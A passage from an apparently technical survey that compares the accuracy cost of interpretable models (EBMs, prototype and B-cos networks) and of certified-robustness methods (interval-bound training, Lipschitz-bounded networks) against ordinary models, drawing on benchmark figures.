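| Random forest | 1,138 | 1,151 | 1,130 | 23.4% |
| Linear model | 949 | 1,027 | 397 | 34.6% |

All of these are tuned except TabPFN-3.5, which runs with default settings. XGBoost's 116-point lead over the EBM means it should win about 66% of the time. The figure is 60% for classification and 86% for regression, although 13 tables are too few to estimate the regression figure precisely.

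Elo counts wins but ignores their margins. The last column suggests that the EBM's error is roughly 4% higher than XGBoost's, though this is only a rough average because the benchmark measures error differently for different kinds of task. XGBoost with default settings has a rating of 1,209, slightly below the tuned EBM, so a comparison with an untuned baseline would have found no capability gap.

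The gap is larger with newer models. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model. Its first versions learned from many synthetic tables, and it predicts on a new table by taking the labelled rows as context, without further training. By the same rough calculation, the EBM's error is 17% higher than that of TabPFN-3.5, and XGBoost's is 13% higher. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the model's technical report, notes that the top ten entries on TabArena are now all foundation models or automated systems that search over and combine models. In percentage points the lead is modest, typically 2 to 4 points of accuracy over boosted trees according to *TabTune* (2025).

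In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scores higher than TabPFN-3, an earlier version of the foundation model TabPFN, on four of eight medical tables and lower on the other four. The two are within two points of each other on six of the eight. On eICU, a set of intensive-care records, XGBoost scores 0.792 and TabPFN-3 scores 0.759.

Not all of the 17% should be attributed to transparency, because TabPFN has learned from many other tables and the EBM has seen only one. Some of that knowledge can be passed to an EBM. Jia and colleagues fit TabPFN to a table, use a post-hoc method to find the interactions that matter most to its predictions, and build an EBM with those interactions as extra terms. These EBMs generally predicted better than ones that used the standard method of choosing pairs. On a collection of regression tables, their average rank among six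 models was 2.26 (by mean absolute error), behind TabPFN at 1.63 but ahead of XGBoost at 3.30.

That last result seems to contradict TabArena, where EBMs do worst on regression. The most likely reason is that Jia and colleagues used only small tables, with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 columns. With so little data, an additive form helps prevent overfitting.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

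Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones, partly because opaque models are often no more accurate when the input features are meaningful. In a 2018 contest on credit data, the company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and according to Rudin, the interpretable models performed as well as the explained black boxes.

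The other part concerns the explanations, by which Rudin means a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it agreed with the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. Even where its outputs match the original's, it may compute them differently. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an approximation can use race even if the original does not. For images, explanations often highlight the regions that most affect the output. Rudin shows a picture of a husky for which the highlighted regions look essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

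COMPAS also has practical problems. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who cannot see how the score is calculated may not know to allow for that. Long questionnaires make mistakes more likely. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of forms will contain at least one.

I think the argument about imitation is strongest against the methods it was aimed at. Circuit analysis, for instance, looks at the network's own parts, so it can't go wrong in quite the same way by substituting a different model, though a pruned circuit is still an approximation.

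Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models to find faults in the data, then fixing those faults. Benchmarks such as TabArena hold the data fixed, so they don't measure this benefit. But post-hoc analysis can also expose bad data. Rudin accepts this for a network that had learned to look for the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the equipment, not the patient's illness.

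Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models need more computation, more of an analyst's time and more knowledge of the subject. Rudin had yet to find a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but the examples are mostly from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit, where the data usually come in tables.

### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Rudin's explanation for these results uses the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, and $f^*$ is the best model in a class $\mathcal{F}$, then for a tolerance $\theta$ the set is

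$$R(\theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \theta \}.$$

If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions under which one can prove that it does, without searching for the model. The basic argument assumes that every model in $\mathcal{F}$ has a simple model within distance $\delta$. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius $\delta$, the simple model nearest to the ball's centre must then be in the set.

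The argument holds only if the set of good models is large and simple models are spread densely enough that at least one falls inside that set.

Noisy outcomes help with the first. Suppose there are two possible answers, and that even the best rule is wrong with probability $q$ on every case because of chance. Where another model disagrees with that rule, it is right with probability $q$ instead of $1-q$. If it disagrees on a fraction $d$ of cases, it loses

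$$d\,(1 - 2q)$$

in accuracy. With no noise, a model that may lose one percentage point can differ from the best rule on only 1% of cases. With $q = 0.3$ it can differ on 2.5%, and with $q = 0.45$ on 10%. Whether someone will be arrested or default on a loan depends on much that no table records, so many different rules end up with about the same accuracy. Rudin treats similar scores from very different algorithms as a sign of a large Rashomon set. The overlapping scores that Billa and colleagues found for classification fit this picture.

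When a dataset's columns are already meaningful, a short rule can perform nearly as well as a complicated one. "Number of prior offences", for example, condenses years of records into one relevant number that a short rule can use.

Even for tables, the argument can establish that a good simple model exists, but finding it may be hard. The argument also depends on which model counts as the best. Rudin suggested boosted trees as the reference. If a foundation model lowers the best achievable error, fewer models fall within the same tolerance, and an EBM that used to qualify may no longer do so.

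With raw pixels, the second requirement fails. Take two neighbouring pixels, each either dark (0) or light (1), and suppose the task is to detect an edge, meaning that the two differ. For any sum of one-pixel curves $f(x_1,x_2) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$,

$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0).$$

The model therefore cannot give high scores to both pairs that differ and low scores to both pairs that match. A pairwise term would fix this example, but recognising a bird depends on many pixels jointly, and moving the bird slightly changes nearly all of them. The task may have a huge number of accurate networks and still no short rule about pixels that is close to any of them. Image labels also tend to be less noisy than arrests or defaults, so a model has to make fewer errors to match the best one. Text has a similar problem, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. An additive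 model of word counts gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same score.

### Readable parts for image networks

Rudin accepts that sparsity in pixels makes no sense, and proposes that image networks should instead reason by pointing to parts, as a birdwatcher might. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built such a network, the prototypical part network or ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each patch. The next layer holds a set of prototypes, each a vector that matches a patch of some training image, such as the head of a particular sparrow. This layer measures the squared distance between each prototype and each patch, and turns small distances into high similarity scores. A weighted sum of these scores gives the score for each species. The network learns its prototypes during training, whereas a concept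 bottleneck uses concepts that people have named.

Chen and colleagues report that their prototype network was about as accurate as the same network without the prototype layer. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) reports that a later variant, Gen-ProtoPNet, reached 87.27% accuracy, compared with 88.54% for its baseline, which means it made about 11% more errors. Prototype networks are also harder to train than ordinary ones.

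This design adds less interpretability than it first appears to. The weighted sum at the end is readable, but the distances are between internal vectors produced by an ordinary, opaque network. A user can see that the model matched two patches, but not whether it matched their colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a method for explaining the prototypes after training, which brings post-hoc analysis back into a model designed to avoid it. The match can also depend on details people hardly notice. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, notes that noise and JPEG compression artefacts can corrupt the similarity scores. Patches that look alike to a person may therefore score as dissimilar, or the reverse.

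B-cos networks apply a constraint at every layer instead of adding a readable layer at the end. An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by a weight vector $w$. If $w$ has length 1 and $\theta$ is the angle between the two, the result is $\|x\|\cos\theta$. A B-cos unit computes

$$\|x\| \, |\cos\theta|^{B} \, \operatorname{sign}(\cos\theta) \;=\; |\cos\theta|^{B-1} \, (w \cdot x).$$

With $B = 1$, this is the ordinary unit. With $B = 2$, an input at 60° to the weights produces half the ordinary response, while an input in the same direction as the weights still produces the full response. To get strong responses, training has to turn the weights towards the patterns that matter in the images, so the weights come to resemble those patterns.

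This helps because, as the right-hand side of the formula shows, each unit multiplies its input by fixed numbers for a given image. The layers therefore combine into a single matrix $W(x)$, and the network's output is exactly $W(x)\,x$. Each pixel's contribution can be read from the matrix, and the contributions add up to the score. An ordinary ReLU network without constant terms also reduces to a matrix for each image, but its entries tend to look like noise.

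*B-cos Networks* (2022) reports the CIFAR-10 accuracy of simple networks with different values of $B$. Accuracy was 93.5% at $B = 1$, rose to 93.8% and then fell to 92.4% at $B = 2.5$. Over the same range, the explanations became much better at picking out the relevant part of the image. A small increase in $B$ therefore did not reduce accuracy, while the largest led to about 17% more errors than $B = 1$. These networks lacked common modern features such as skip connections, and ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same images, so the figures are better evidence of the effect of $B$ than of the full loss in capability. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the method to standard architectures.

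A B-cos explanation is the matrix that the network itself uses to calculate its output, so it is faithful in a way that an imitation model is not. But the matrix is different for every image, so it explains only one prediction at a time, whereas the curves of an EBM describe what the model will do with any input.

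## How much accuracy does certified training give up?

On CIFAR-10, the strongest B-cos setting lowered an image network's accuracy by about one percentage point. Certified training, which prepares a network so that a verifier can prove that its answers are robust, lowers accuracy on the same images by roughly 10 to 37 points, depending on the perturbation radius. Some of that loss comes from making the network robust, and the rest comes from making its robustness provable.

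### Why ordinary networks resist proof

An exact verifier begins by bounding the input to every ReLU over all permitted changes to an image. If both bounds have the same sign, the verifier can treat the unit as linear. If zero lies between them, the unit is *unstable*, and the verifier may have to consider two cases. Current verifiers use *branch and bound*. They split on one unstable unit, compute quick approximate bounds for each case, drop any case those bounds settle, and split the rest again. This often avoids most of the $2^n$ cases that $n$ unstable units can produce, but each extra unstable unit can still double the work.

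Adversarial training doesn't remove enough unstable units to make verification practical. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that retrained the main certified-training methods under equal conditions, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on 72% of test images at a radius of 2/255, meaning that each colour value could change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. But a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten test images.

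Ten images is a small sample. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) checked 500 images per dataset on similar adversarially trained networks, allowing up to 600 seconds per image. The verifier succeeded on 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and on none at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and slightly larger pictures, it succeeded on 17.4% at 1/255. If that were the true rate, a sample of ten images would still contain no successes about 15% of the time, so the benchmark's "approximately zero" for TinyImageNet may be too low.

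An early remedy was to train the instability away. Xiao and colleagues, whose sparse digit classifier appeared earlier, added a penalty for each ReLU with lower bound $l$ and upper bound $u$ on its input:

$$-\tanh(1 + u\,l).$$

The penalty is about −1 for bounds of 1 and 2 and about +0.76 for bounds of −1 and 2, so training pushes both bounds to the same side of zero. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the penalty cut the average solving time from 6.43 seconds to 0.49. Natural accuracy fell by 0.26 points, and the share of images with proofs rose from 91.58% to 94.33%. Across three radii, verification became 4 to 13 times faster, and accuracy fell by less than half a point. A stronger penalty made verification 65 times faster but lowered accuracy by one point.

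On CIFAR-10, which was much harder, the speed-up was only 1.6 to 3.7 times. At a radius of 8/255, natural accuracy dropped from 50.69% to 40.45%. The share of images proved robust nearly tripled, from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%, which suggests that the network became less robust even as it became easier to verify. Larger networks were also harder to verify. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, a bigger network withstood slightly more attacks than the small one, but the verifier proved robustness for only 59.60% of images, compared with 80.68% for the small network.

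### Training against interval bounds

Most later methods put interval bound propagation (IBP) directly into the training loss. IBP represents the possible values entering a layer by a centre $c$ and a half-width $r$ for each value. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns them into

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. A ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval separately, and the next layer repeats the process.

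The function $|x|$ can be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the first layer produces $x$ and $-x$, which both have the interval $[-1, 1]$. The ReLUs turn each interval into $[0, 1]$. Adding them gives $[0, 2]$, although the true range is $[0, 1]$. IBP allows for both ReLUs reaching their maximum at once, as in the earlier three-point example.

Such errors can compound with depth. The function $2|x| - 1$ maps $[-1, 1]$ onto itself, so the output stays in that range after repeated applications. But IBP's upper bound is 3 after one application, 7 after two and 15 after three.

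During training, IBP computes a lower bound on the correct label's score and an upper bound on each wrong label's score. The loss uses these bounds in place of the network's actual scores. If the correct label's lower bound is higher than every wrong label's upper bound, the network is provably robust on that image. Training starts with a radius of zero and raises it gradually because the bounds would otherwise be too loose at first to learn from.

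The formula for $r'$ shows how the network loses capability. It removes the minus signs from the weights, so positive and negative weights cannot cancel, and the network can keep its intervals narrow only by using smaller weights or switching units off. Networks trained with IBP do switch many units off. They also give up computations that rely on two units never being active together, such as $|x|$.

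Newer methods therefore apply the interval bound less strictly:

- CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and a tighter linear bound for the final scores. In its original form, it shifts towards plain intervals as training goes on.
- SABR runs an attack to find a harmful input, then passes only a small box around that point through the network. In the $|x|$ example, an attack looking for a large output finds $x = 1$. A box one fifth as wide as the full region, kept inside it, covers 0.6 to 1. IBP's upper bound on this box is exactly 1, instead of 2.
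- TAPS splits the network, using intervals for the first part and an attack for the second. Intervals overestimate the worst case and attacks underestimate it, so the errors partly cancel.
- MTL-IBP mixes the loss under attack with the interval loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP do not compute a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a separate branch-and-bound verifier produces them after training. The verifier can also handle fairly loose intervals, so the network has more freedom in how it uses its units.

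The interval loss can be given a very small weight. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, varied this weight, $\alpha$, between 0.05 and 0.0005 in a close relative of MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet. As $\alpha$ fell, natural and adversarial accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but it dropped sharply once the interval loss became too weak to keep the network verifiable.

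### Why tighter bounds train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter bounds trained worse networks than loose intervals did, even though a tighter bound ought to restrict the network less. They measured how tight several bounds were on an ordinary MNIST network, then trained a new network with each bound and used the same bound for the proofs, at a radius of 0.3.

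| Bound | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

With a perfect training algorithm, a strictly tighter bound could never do worse than a looser one, because it certifies every network that the looser one does. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but scored three points lower, so the problem must be in the search for good weights.

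One cause is that some tight bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Consider the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $w$ is a weight close to zero. Its true minimum is 1. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with a straight line, either zero or the unit's input, chosen by a simple rule. When $w$ is just below zero, the line is zero and the bound on the output is 1. When $w$ is just above zero, the line is the input, which can be as low as about −1, so the bound drops to about 0. Gradient descent follows the local slope, which doesn't reflect this drop. IBP gives the correct bound of 1 in both cases.

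Tight bounds can also be very complicated functions of the weights. If only the first layer's weights move along a line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear. The bounds from DeepZ and CROWN are ratios of polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 in a network with just three weight layers of 100 units. Bounds this complicated can create many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of jumps by widening IBP's intervals by a fixed amount, then making other versions with slightly narrower intervals but added jumps. At one setting, the smooth version reached 77.3% certified accuracy, and a version with few jumps and tighter bounds reached 79.6%. With a thousand times as many jumps, training failed and certified accuracy fell to 11.3%, about what a network gets by always giving the same digit. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison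 between existing bounds, which differ in several ways at once. They also tried to repair the tight bounds, but fixing one property usually harmed another, and no repaired version beat IBP.

The paradox applies when training uses a single bound throughout. Schemes that mix bounds can avoid it. For example, CROWN-IBP often beats plain IBP by starting with the tight bound and ending with the loose one. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) smooths the loss to address its jumps. In 2025, however, *CTBENCH* still described intervals as the most effective bound for training.

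Theoretical results had left open whether certified training does badly because suitable networks don't exist at practical sizes or because training fails to find them. The paradox shows that training is at least part of the problem, so better training could remove some of the capability cost, though the paradox doesn't show how much.

### Separating robustness from proof

The next table gives the *CTBENCH* results. Each cell lists natural, adversarial and certified accuracy in percent. All the networks use the same seven-layer convolutional design, and the adversarial training uses PGD, an attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss.

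| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.27 / – / – | 91.27 / – / – | 47.96 / – / – |
| Adversarial | 88.67 / 72.41 / ≈0 | 78.71 / 35.93 / ≈0 | 46.78 / 33.16 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.84 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.28 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.77 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.31 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 65.56 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 36.11 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 21.16 / 20.96 |
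| TAPS | 74.44 / 62.62 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.69 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.71 / 21.58 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |

Adversarial training lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered images (its natural accuracy), and certified training lowers it further. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255, natural accuracy falls from 91.27% with standard training to 88.67% with adversarial training, a loss of 2.6 points, and to 78.82% with certified training, a loss of another 9.9. At 8/255, adversarial training lowers it to 78.71%, a loss of 12.6 points, and certified training lowers it to 54.28%, a loss of another 24.4. The certified network at 8/255 is provably robust on only 35.41% of test images.

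On TinyImageNet, accuracy drops 1.2 points for robustness and 10.8 for provability. The drop for provability is larger in all three settings, at about twice the drop for robustness at the large radius on CIFAR-10 and about nine times on TinyImageNet.

On MNIST, the easy case, MTL-IBP loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. Standard training reaches 99.50%, while MTL-IBP reaches 99.18% at a radius of 0.1 (98.37% certified) and 98.74% at a radius of 0.3 (93.90% certified). At the larger radius, though, the network makes about two and a half times as many errors on unperturbed digits as it does with standard training. A network with spare capacity can evidently satisfy the interval bound and still do the task. However, certified-training methods tend to fail on the same images. At the 0.3 radius, 452 of the 10,000 test images had no proof from any of six methods, and there would have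 been none if the methods had failed independently. Combining them would therefore recover few of the missing proofs.

Comparing only natural accuracy oversimplifies the tradeoff, because certified and adversarial training don't produce equally robust networks. At 2/255, MTL-IBP also loses 4.7 points of adversarial accuracy. At 8/255 it matches PGD training, but EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, reaches 42.48% adversarial accuracy and 78.95% natural accuracy, far ahead on both. Certified training can sometimes help against attacks. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) found that plain IBP beat a strong PGD baseline on CIFAR-10 at large radii, with shallower networks and longer training. In the benchmark's setting, though, someone who only needs resistance to known attacks would do better with adversarial training.

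The choice of baseline also understates the total loss of accuracy. The standard network scores 91.27% because it has the modest design used in certified training, while larger ordinary networks exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. Someone who didn't need a proof would have no reason to use the smaller network. Compared with well-tuned larger networks, MTL-IBP loses at least 16 points at 2/255 and 40 at 8/255.

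Better verifiers could recover little of this loss, so most further gains have to come from training. For MTL-IBP at 8/255, certified accuracy is only 0.6 points below adversarial accuracy, and a perfect verifier could add at most that difference. At 2/255 the gap is 3.3 points.

### Better tuning and better teachers

Each row of the *CTBENCH* table is one point on a trade-off, chosen mainly for high certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for the whole Pareto front of each method. They used an automatic optimiser to try 300 combinations of settings per method and benchmark, scored them with fast approximate proofs, and then checked the best ones with an exact verifier.

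Correcting the poor tuning mentioned earlier brought large gains. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP's natural accuracy rose from 67.60% in *CTBENCH* to 76.33%, and its certified accuracy rose from 57.11% to 60.94%. On TinyImageNet, SABR's natural accuracy rose from 30.58% to 42.10%, and its certified accuracy from 20.96% to 27.42%. Several of the improvements came from giving natural accuracy more weight during training. Earlier researchers had dropped a gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the interval loss, and restoring it helped both IBP and CROWN-IBP.

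No method was best in every setting. At the small radii, SABR was best for high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods in the main comparison contributed to the combined front. Plain IBP, which dates from 2018, reached 52.59% natural accuracy with 35.09% certified there. Years of newer methods added less than two points to either figure, with MTL-IBP reaching 54.18% and 35.27%.

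Certified training can also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma trains a student network to reproduce the teacher's internal features, with an interval loss to keep the student verifiable. Averaged over six runs, the student reached 81.59% natural and 64.43% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its natural accuracy was almost three points higher than that of MTL-IBP in *CTBENCH*, at the same certified accuracy.

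The table below recalculates the accuracy given up for provability, in percentage points, always starting from the *CTBENCH* adversarial network. For Kaulen and colleagues, it uses the highest natural accuracy among their tabulated networks whose certified accuracy is at most half a point below MTL-IBP's in *CTBENCH*. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of that size as run-to-run variation. De Palma's averages also meet the half-point condition.

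| Setting | Robustness cost | Provability cost, *CTBENCH* | Provability cost, Kaulen and colleagues | Provability cost, De Palma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.6 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.6 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 23.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 4.7 | 2.9 |

Weak tuning or weak training methods caused a third or more of the apparent accuracy loss at small radii, but almost none of it at a radius of 8/255.

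The smaller figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Researchers commonly choose settings using the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they used a held-out fifth of the training images instead, the fronts for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were worse for every method. They also trained each combination only once, which favours lucky runs.

De Palma's averages don't rest on a single lucky run, but they may depend on the teacher. Melis and colleagues reran the method on TinyImageNet with their own teacher and got almost the same natural accuracy, 43.79%, but only 23.57% certified accuracy, about four points lower than De Palma reports. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. Their own method, in which the student copies the teacher's output probabilities instead of its internal features, trades natural accuracy for certified accuracy.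 On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reached 65.08% certified accuracy, the highest of the methods compared here, with 79.21% natural accuracy.

The accuracy loss was small on TinyImageNet but larger at the same radius on a harder dataset, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Training for provability lowered natural accuracy there by about 12 points, from 40.30% for De Palma's teacher to 28.17% for the student. Average certified accuracy was 14.12%.

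Measurements in *CTBENCH* suggest why the accuracy loss persists at large radii. *CTBENCH* divides the width of a network's true output range, estimated with a local linear approximation, by the width that IBP computes. In the $|x|$ example this ratio is one half. At small radii, the best certified networks have a ratio close to zero, meaning that their intervals are very loose and certification depends mostly on the verifier used after training. Networks trained for large radii have much higher ratios because they have to keep their intervals narrow, which subjects them to the full restriction on weights and active units. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at 8/255. At that radius, SortNet, a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy with 54.84% natural accuracy.

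### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers every permitted change to one image, including changes that no known attack would find. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each may change by at most 2/255, it can take up to five values, so there are as many as $5^{3072}$ possible images (about $10^{2147}$), far too many to test individually.

The guarantee is also narrow because it covers only small changes to each colour value, and 2/255 is less than 1% of the brightness range. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change many values by far more than that, so the certificate doesn't cover the shifted picture. It doesn't cover rotations, stickers or most changes in lighting either. Networks with certified training sometimes handle such changes better anyway. *CTBENCH* tested 15 corruptions of MNIST digits and found that certified training improved on standard training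 for many of them but failed on changes in brightness.

Certified accuracy counts the test images that the network classifies correctly and that also have a proof. It describes the test set as a whole, so each new image needs its own proof. That proof shows only that the network gives the same answer throughout the region. The answer may be wrong, and a user can't check it if the image has no label.

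Those proofs take time, and some of the progress in natural accuracy depends on it. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds gave the same front in 208 hours. Fast approximate bounds are much faster still, but they prove less. In the original MTL-IBP results, they certified 51.35% of images, compared with 63.24% for branch and bound. An earlier IBP network had already reached 52.85%, with 66.84% natural accuracy against 80.11% for MTL-IBP. Someone limited to the fast bounds would therefore gain 13 points of natural accuracy from MTL-IBP, but no additional proofs.

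## Do Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomised smoothing make guarantees cheaper?

The verifiers that complete the proofs after certified training can take up to 1,000 seconds per image. Two other approaches avoid them. The first is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, so that a single ordinary run is enough for a proof. The second, randomised smoothing, works with almost any classifier but requires running it thousands of times on noisy copies of the image. On large photographs, Lipschitz-bounded networks lose a great deal of accuracy, while randomised smoothing keeps much more of it but needs far more computation.

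### From a margin to a radius

Both approaches usually measure changes in the $\ell_2$ norm, which is straight-line distance: square the change in each colour value, add the squares and take the square root. Suppose a network's scores $F(x)$ move by at most $K$ for each unit that the input moves. The answer can change only if some other label closes the gap to the winning label $y$. When the scores move a distance $D$, the gap between two of them shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,D$, which happens if one falls and the other rises by equal amounts. The answer therefore stays the same within a radius of

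$$r = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

If a network with $K = 1$ gives an image 1.9 for "cat", 1.5 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 0.4 and the certified radius is $0.4/1.414 \approx 0.28$. This is twice 36/255 (about 0.14), the radius that papers on these networks most often report. Certifying a radius of 1 would require a margin of 1.41. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help, because $K$ also becomes ten times larger. Training has to find a function that separates the classes while changing slowly. A common method subtracts a fixed amount from the correct label's score during training, so that the network learns to score the correct label above the others by at least that amount.

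The outputs of ordinary networks change much faster with the input than those of Lipschitz-bounded networks. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), plots the margin of an ordinary network around a CIFAR-10 image. The margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network certifies a radius of about 0.24.

The easy way to bound $K$ is to multiply the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The product is often far too large, because the next layer may shrink the direction that one layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their constants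 is 4. After ten such pairs, the bound is about a million, so the certified radius is about a million times too small.

Orthogonal matrices solve this problem. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so each has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and so does any product of them. The functions between the layers should also preserve length where possible. A ReLU does not, so the bound remains valid but is looser. Taking absolute values or sorting the values in small groups instead avoids most of this looseness.

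Existence proofs suggest that Lipschitz-bounded networks are expressive enough within their bound. Brau and colleagues report that some designs can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1, though nobody has proved this for several outputs. The bigger restriction may be on architecture. Standard attention, the core of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies parts of the input by each other. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

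### Scaling to two billion parameters

Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation. Most methods train unconstrained parameters and convert them into orthogonal matrices on every pass. BRONet, for example, builds its convolutions with Fourier transforms and complex numbers. LiResNet instead estimates how much each block of layers can stretch its input and penalises large estimates.

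*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts with orthogonal matrices and updates each one by multiplying it by a small rotation. An exact rotation has the form $e^{A}$, where the matrix $A$ changes sign when transposed. The steps are usually small enough to approximate this by $I + A + \tfrac12 A^2$, and larger steps use another term or two. The approximation errors would accumulate, so *LipNeXt* resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

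They also dropped convolutions, the usual way for an image network to combine neighbouring positions. They proved that a convolution on a single grid of values, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the grid and, if the entry is −1, flips the sign of its values. A LipNeXt block therefore mixes its channels (the grids of values) with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one position, mixes them again and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the results. Removing the shifts lowered natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel instead of a quarter lowered it to 79.0%.

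The next table gives results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each cell shows natural and certified accuracy in percent. The results for the two radii come from separately trained models.

| Model | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet, with synthetic training images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
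| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At the small radius, the larger LipNeXt beats LiResNet by 11.4 points of natural accuracy and 6.2 points of certified accuracy, with about 40 times as many parameters. Its lead over BRONet in certified accuracy nearly disappears when BRONet also trains on synthetic images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet. At radius 1, the improvement is larger, and natural accuracy more than doubles. Training time increases much less than the parameter count, partly because LipNeXt trains stably with 16-bit numbers. One pass through the data takes 17.8 minutes on eight H100 chips, compared with 5.3 for LiResNet.

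The loss of capability is still very large. BEiT-large, an ordinary classifier with 305 million parameters that was already available in 2022, reaches 88.6% on ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still used it as its ordinary classifier. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a natural accuracy 31.6 points lower than BEiT-large's at the small radius and 47.6 points lower at radius 1. BEiT-large had extra training data, so the constraint doesn't account for the whole gap, but the gap would be larger with a better ordinary classifier.

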